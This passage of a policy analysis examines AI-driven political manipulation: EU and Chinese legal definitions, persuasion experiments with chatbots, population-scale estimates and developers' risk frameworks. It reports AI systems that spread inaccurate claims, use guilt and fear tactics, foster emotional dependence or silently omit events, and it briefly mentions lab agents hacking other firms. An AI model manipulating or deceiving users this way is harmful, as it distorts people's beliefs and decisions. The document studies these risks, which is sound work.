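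4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

None of the conditions refers to a political view. The Article also requires a distorted decision, so changing someone's belief is not enough. TC260's entries on cognitive risk have no such requirement.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, separate manipulation from "lawful persuasion". Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. Consent also matters, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. The Commission adds that a practice is more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with laws that uphold transparency, fairness and individual rights. The reference to rights is important because, if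 compliance with any law were enough, a government could make its own propaganda count as persuasion.

The Act does not define "subliminal", which leaves the term's scope open to dispute. The Commission's examples include images shown too briefly to notice, but also misdirection and altering a user's sense of time. If Noggle is right that popular accounts wildly exaggerate the power of subliminal advertising, a narrow reading would leave this part of the ban with almost nothing to prohibit. A broad reading could cover many ordinary recommendation systems, because few users understand how these systems influence them.

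Interpretations of the word "purposefully" conflict. *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a post on the legal blog Privacy World, takes the guidelines to mean that a provider or deployer must intend significant harm. In fact, the guidelines extend the ban to systems that learned manipulation from their training data without anyone intending it, though not to incidental behaviour if the provider has taken proper precautions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, suggested a similar reading, in which a systematic pattern of manipulation counts as intent and a chance occurrence does not. The Commission's reading is stronger because the Article covers the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as the aim. But its guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court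 could disagree.

The "significant harm" condition narrows the ban most. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities are to consider its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, and how vulnerable the victims are. Wider harm to society can also count, but the harm to individuals must always be significant. Officials therefore cannot ban a message simply because they think it is bad for democracy. A lie that changes many votes may also escape the ban if it hurts nobody in any other way.

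National authorities enforce Article 5 and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission also lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers it. However, the prominent investigations so far have concerned conduct other than manipulation. In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and in early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month. If the Euronews headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is right, the ban on manipulation had not yet been tested.

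### Five cases

The table applies the philosophical definitions, Article 5 and the Framework to the same examples, assuming that AI helped make or spread the video and the article.

| Case | Is it manipulation? | Does Article 5(1)(a) ban it? | Is it a risk in the Framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faked video before a vote | Yes, it deceives viewers about what happened | Perhaps not, if the only effect is on votes | Yes, as cognitive warfare |
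| A truthful foreign article against a government | No, if the source is open and the selection fair | No | Possibly, as interference in internal affairs or social order |
| A companion app that pleads with a user to stay | Klenk: yes, if it ignores the user's reasons. Susser and colleagues: only if something is hidden | Only if serious harm is likely | Yes, since version 2.0, as emotional dependence |
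| A tailored news feed | Depends on what readers know and control | Usually not | Yes, if it creates an information cocoon |
| A chatbot that silently omits a political event | Yes, if the developer hides the gap to steer beliefs | Probably not | Not listed |

The faked video is the easiest case to judge neutrally, because investigators can establish that it is fake without considering which candidate it helps. Article 5 would more readily cover a fake that provoked violence at polling stations than one that only changed how people voted. Separate rules in the Act require labels on deepfakes.

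On the companion app, the Commission is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues. Its guidelines cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist, for example in a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and so puts them at risk of suicide. An app that is merely appealing and keeps people talking is lawful. The Commission also judges the news feed by its design. It treats recommendations as persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control it, whereas TC260 sets no threshold for what counts as an information cocoon.

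The Framework departs furthest from a neutral definition in its treatment of the foreign article and the silent chatbot. TC260's wording could cover the article, which deceives nobody, only because of its political effect. The Framework does not list the chatbot, even though the chatbot may well deceive people and China's content rules give developers a reason to build it.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a history of China in the 1980s and gets a fluent answer that leaves out the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Every short history leaves things out, so the omission alone is weak evidence of manipulation. But if the developer trained the model to avoid the subject and give no sign of it, the student can't easily notice, and the omission fits Susser and colleagues' definition. A notice that the chatbot cannot discuss some events would remove much of the deception. The omission would still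 be censorship, but people can object to censorship on free speech grounds without calling it manipulation.

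## How strongly AI changes what people believe

Even a politically neutral definition of manipulation would matter little if AI hardly changed anyone's mind. Researchers usually test this by having people rate a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A ten-point effect means that the average rating ended ten points closer to the chatbot's side than in a control group, not that one person in ten switched sides. Because the ratings also capture the effect of honest arguments, only part of any effect is manipulation.

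### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

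The models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. TC260's main remedy for information cocoons, a limit on profiling, would therefore do little about this kind of persuasion. But the models had only people's starting opinions and, in some conditions, a few personal details to work with. Tailoring might add more for a chatbot with months of someone's private conversations.

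Making AI more persuasive also made it somewhat less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. They compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate and no more persuasive. Banning false statements would remove a real harm but probably leave most of the persuasive power.

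Opinions of well-known politicians can be harder to move. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) notes that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. It compares the chatbots with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot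 to stick to the facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so hidden influence cannot explain the result.

Newer models can beat skilled humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with elite debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether participants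 felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A short conversation with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, so an AI could influence politics by mobilising one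 side without changing many minds.

Google DeepMind has tried to study manipulation separately from other persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. The researchers told one version of the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

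In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a poor way to measure influence, and China's filing tests have the same weakness. The study is limited because the funds and supplements were fictitious and the results varied widely by country and subject.

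Some Chinese researchers test for persuasion too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes a test in which models try to change the mind of a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time, though a simulated voter is weak evidence about real ones.

### From one conversation to a whole country

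The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average effect on each of them. To find out how many people would agree to one, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) sent at least two messages. If their opinions shifted by an average of 12.9 points at first, with 1.9 points remaining after ten months, as in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among everyone who saw the advert would be 0.11 points at first and 0.02 after ten months.

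The table repeats the calculation for larger audiences. Its middle row uses a survey by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, who found that about 13% of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 election.

| Share of people who have the conversation | Average shift at first | Average shift after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as with the paid advert | 0.11 points | 0.02 points |
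| 13%, as in the British survey | 1.7 points | 0.25 points |
| 50%, a hypothetical case | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

The lower two rows assume that every chatbot pushes in the same direction as hard as it can, which is close to a worst case. All three rows assume that nobody argues back and that ordinary people respond like paid survey participants. Repeated conversations could make the effects larger. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers generally expect partisan media's effects to build up with repetition, but whether this happens with chatbots is still unknown.

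Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes equal 0.04% of the people reached, but they could decide a very close election if they fell in the right places.

They also estimated that winning a vote would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advert. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that adverts have only 1% of the effect in real life that they have in surveys, which was the lowest guess among 12 experts. They made no such reduction for chatbots. With the experts' median guess of 14%, winning a vote by advert would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot.

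### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study misinformation, argued in 2023 that fears about AI-generated falsehoods were overblown. False stories were already abundant and cheap to make, most went unnoticed, and people who wanted them could easily find them. One more fake adds little, because these readers care less about its details than about the broad story it supports. Taiwan's count of 2.3 million "controversial" messages measures supply, which on this view seldom limits misinformation.

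Simon and Altay later applied the argument to elections in *Don't Panic Yet*. They cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, but find little sign that AI decided the 2024 elections.

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the Hackenburg experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a popular post may reach hundreds of times more people than a typical one, but that hardly any message is hundreds of times more persuasive. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

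Distrust can also limit AI's persuasiveness, though less reliably. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion. But people don't seem to discount an argument just because a machine made it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

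The sceptics' argument is strong for fake news stories and unsolicited propaganda, which must compete for attention. It is weaker for private conversations with chatbots, because users start these themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Unlike viral posts, these conversations aren't visible to outsiders.

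So far, ordinary chatbot use looks fairly benign. In experiments by Luettgau and colleagues, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the web did. But a company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could slant its answers to sway users, without buying any adverts.

### Information cocoons

The evidence that tailored feeds trap people in their own opinions is weaker than the evidence that chatbots persuade. A 2022 Reuters Institute review cited British studies estimating that only 6% to 8% of the public are in partisan online news echo chambers. Nyhan and colleagues found that about half of what a typical American Facebook user saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources. When they cut content from these sources by about a third for 23,377 users over three months, they found no measurable effect on political polarisation or belief in false claims.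 Three months may be too short to undo habits built over years, but a strong cocoon effect should have produced some measurable change.

Feeds can still change opinions in other ways. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved users' views to the right on some issues, and switching the algorithm off did not move them back. A cocoon, by contrast, is supposed to reinforce whatever people already think.

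Chatbots could produce something closer to a cocoon, because the user chooses the questions and the system may agree with the user too readily. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched with a conversational AI than with an ordinary search engine, especially if the AI shared their opinion. Those were short laboratory tasks, and it is unclear whether this also happens over months of normal use.

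### How Western institutions weigh the risk

OpenAI was among the first developers to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, it tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour. It later rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which is rarely a good guide to whether messages change minds.

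In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It limited those categories to dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that were measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion that works gradually and fades fits these criteria poorly. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

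Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company said the change built on its research into how AI manipulates people. An April 2026 update added lower warning levels in certain domains to catch less extreme risks sooner.

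Anthropic left persuasion out of the capability thresholds in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged the risk but said persuasion was not yet understood well enough to make firm commitments. In 2026 it was addressing political influence mainly through rules for users, election safeguards and reports on misuse.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories that develop the most advanced models must assess four systemic risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and includes it partly because it threatens democracy and fundamental rights. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, this definition does not require significant harm to individuals. It also lists persuasion among the possible means, which brings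 it closer to TC260's idea of cognitive risk. But the Code requires developers to assess what a model can do to people, and does not list opinions the model must avoid. OpenAI signed the Code, agreeing to assess this risk only months after it dropped persuasion from its own list of risks.

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. It found documented cases of AI manipulation in the real world but no widespread use. The first conclusion looks cautious beside the later contests with debaters and canvassers. But those contests measured how well AI persuades paid participants, not how often people use it to manipulate the public.
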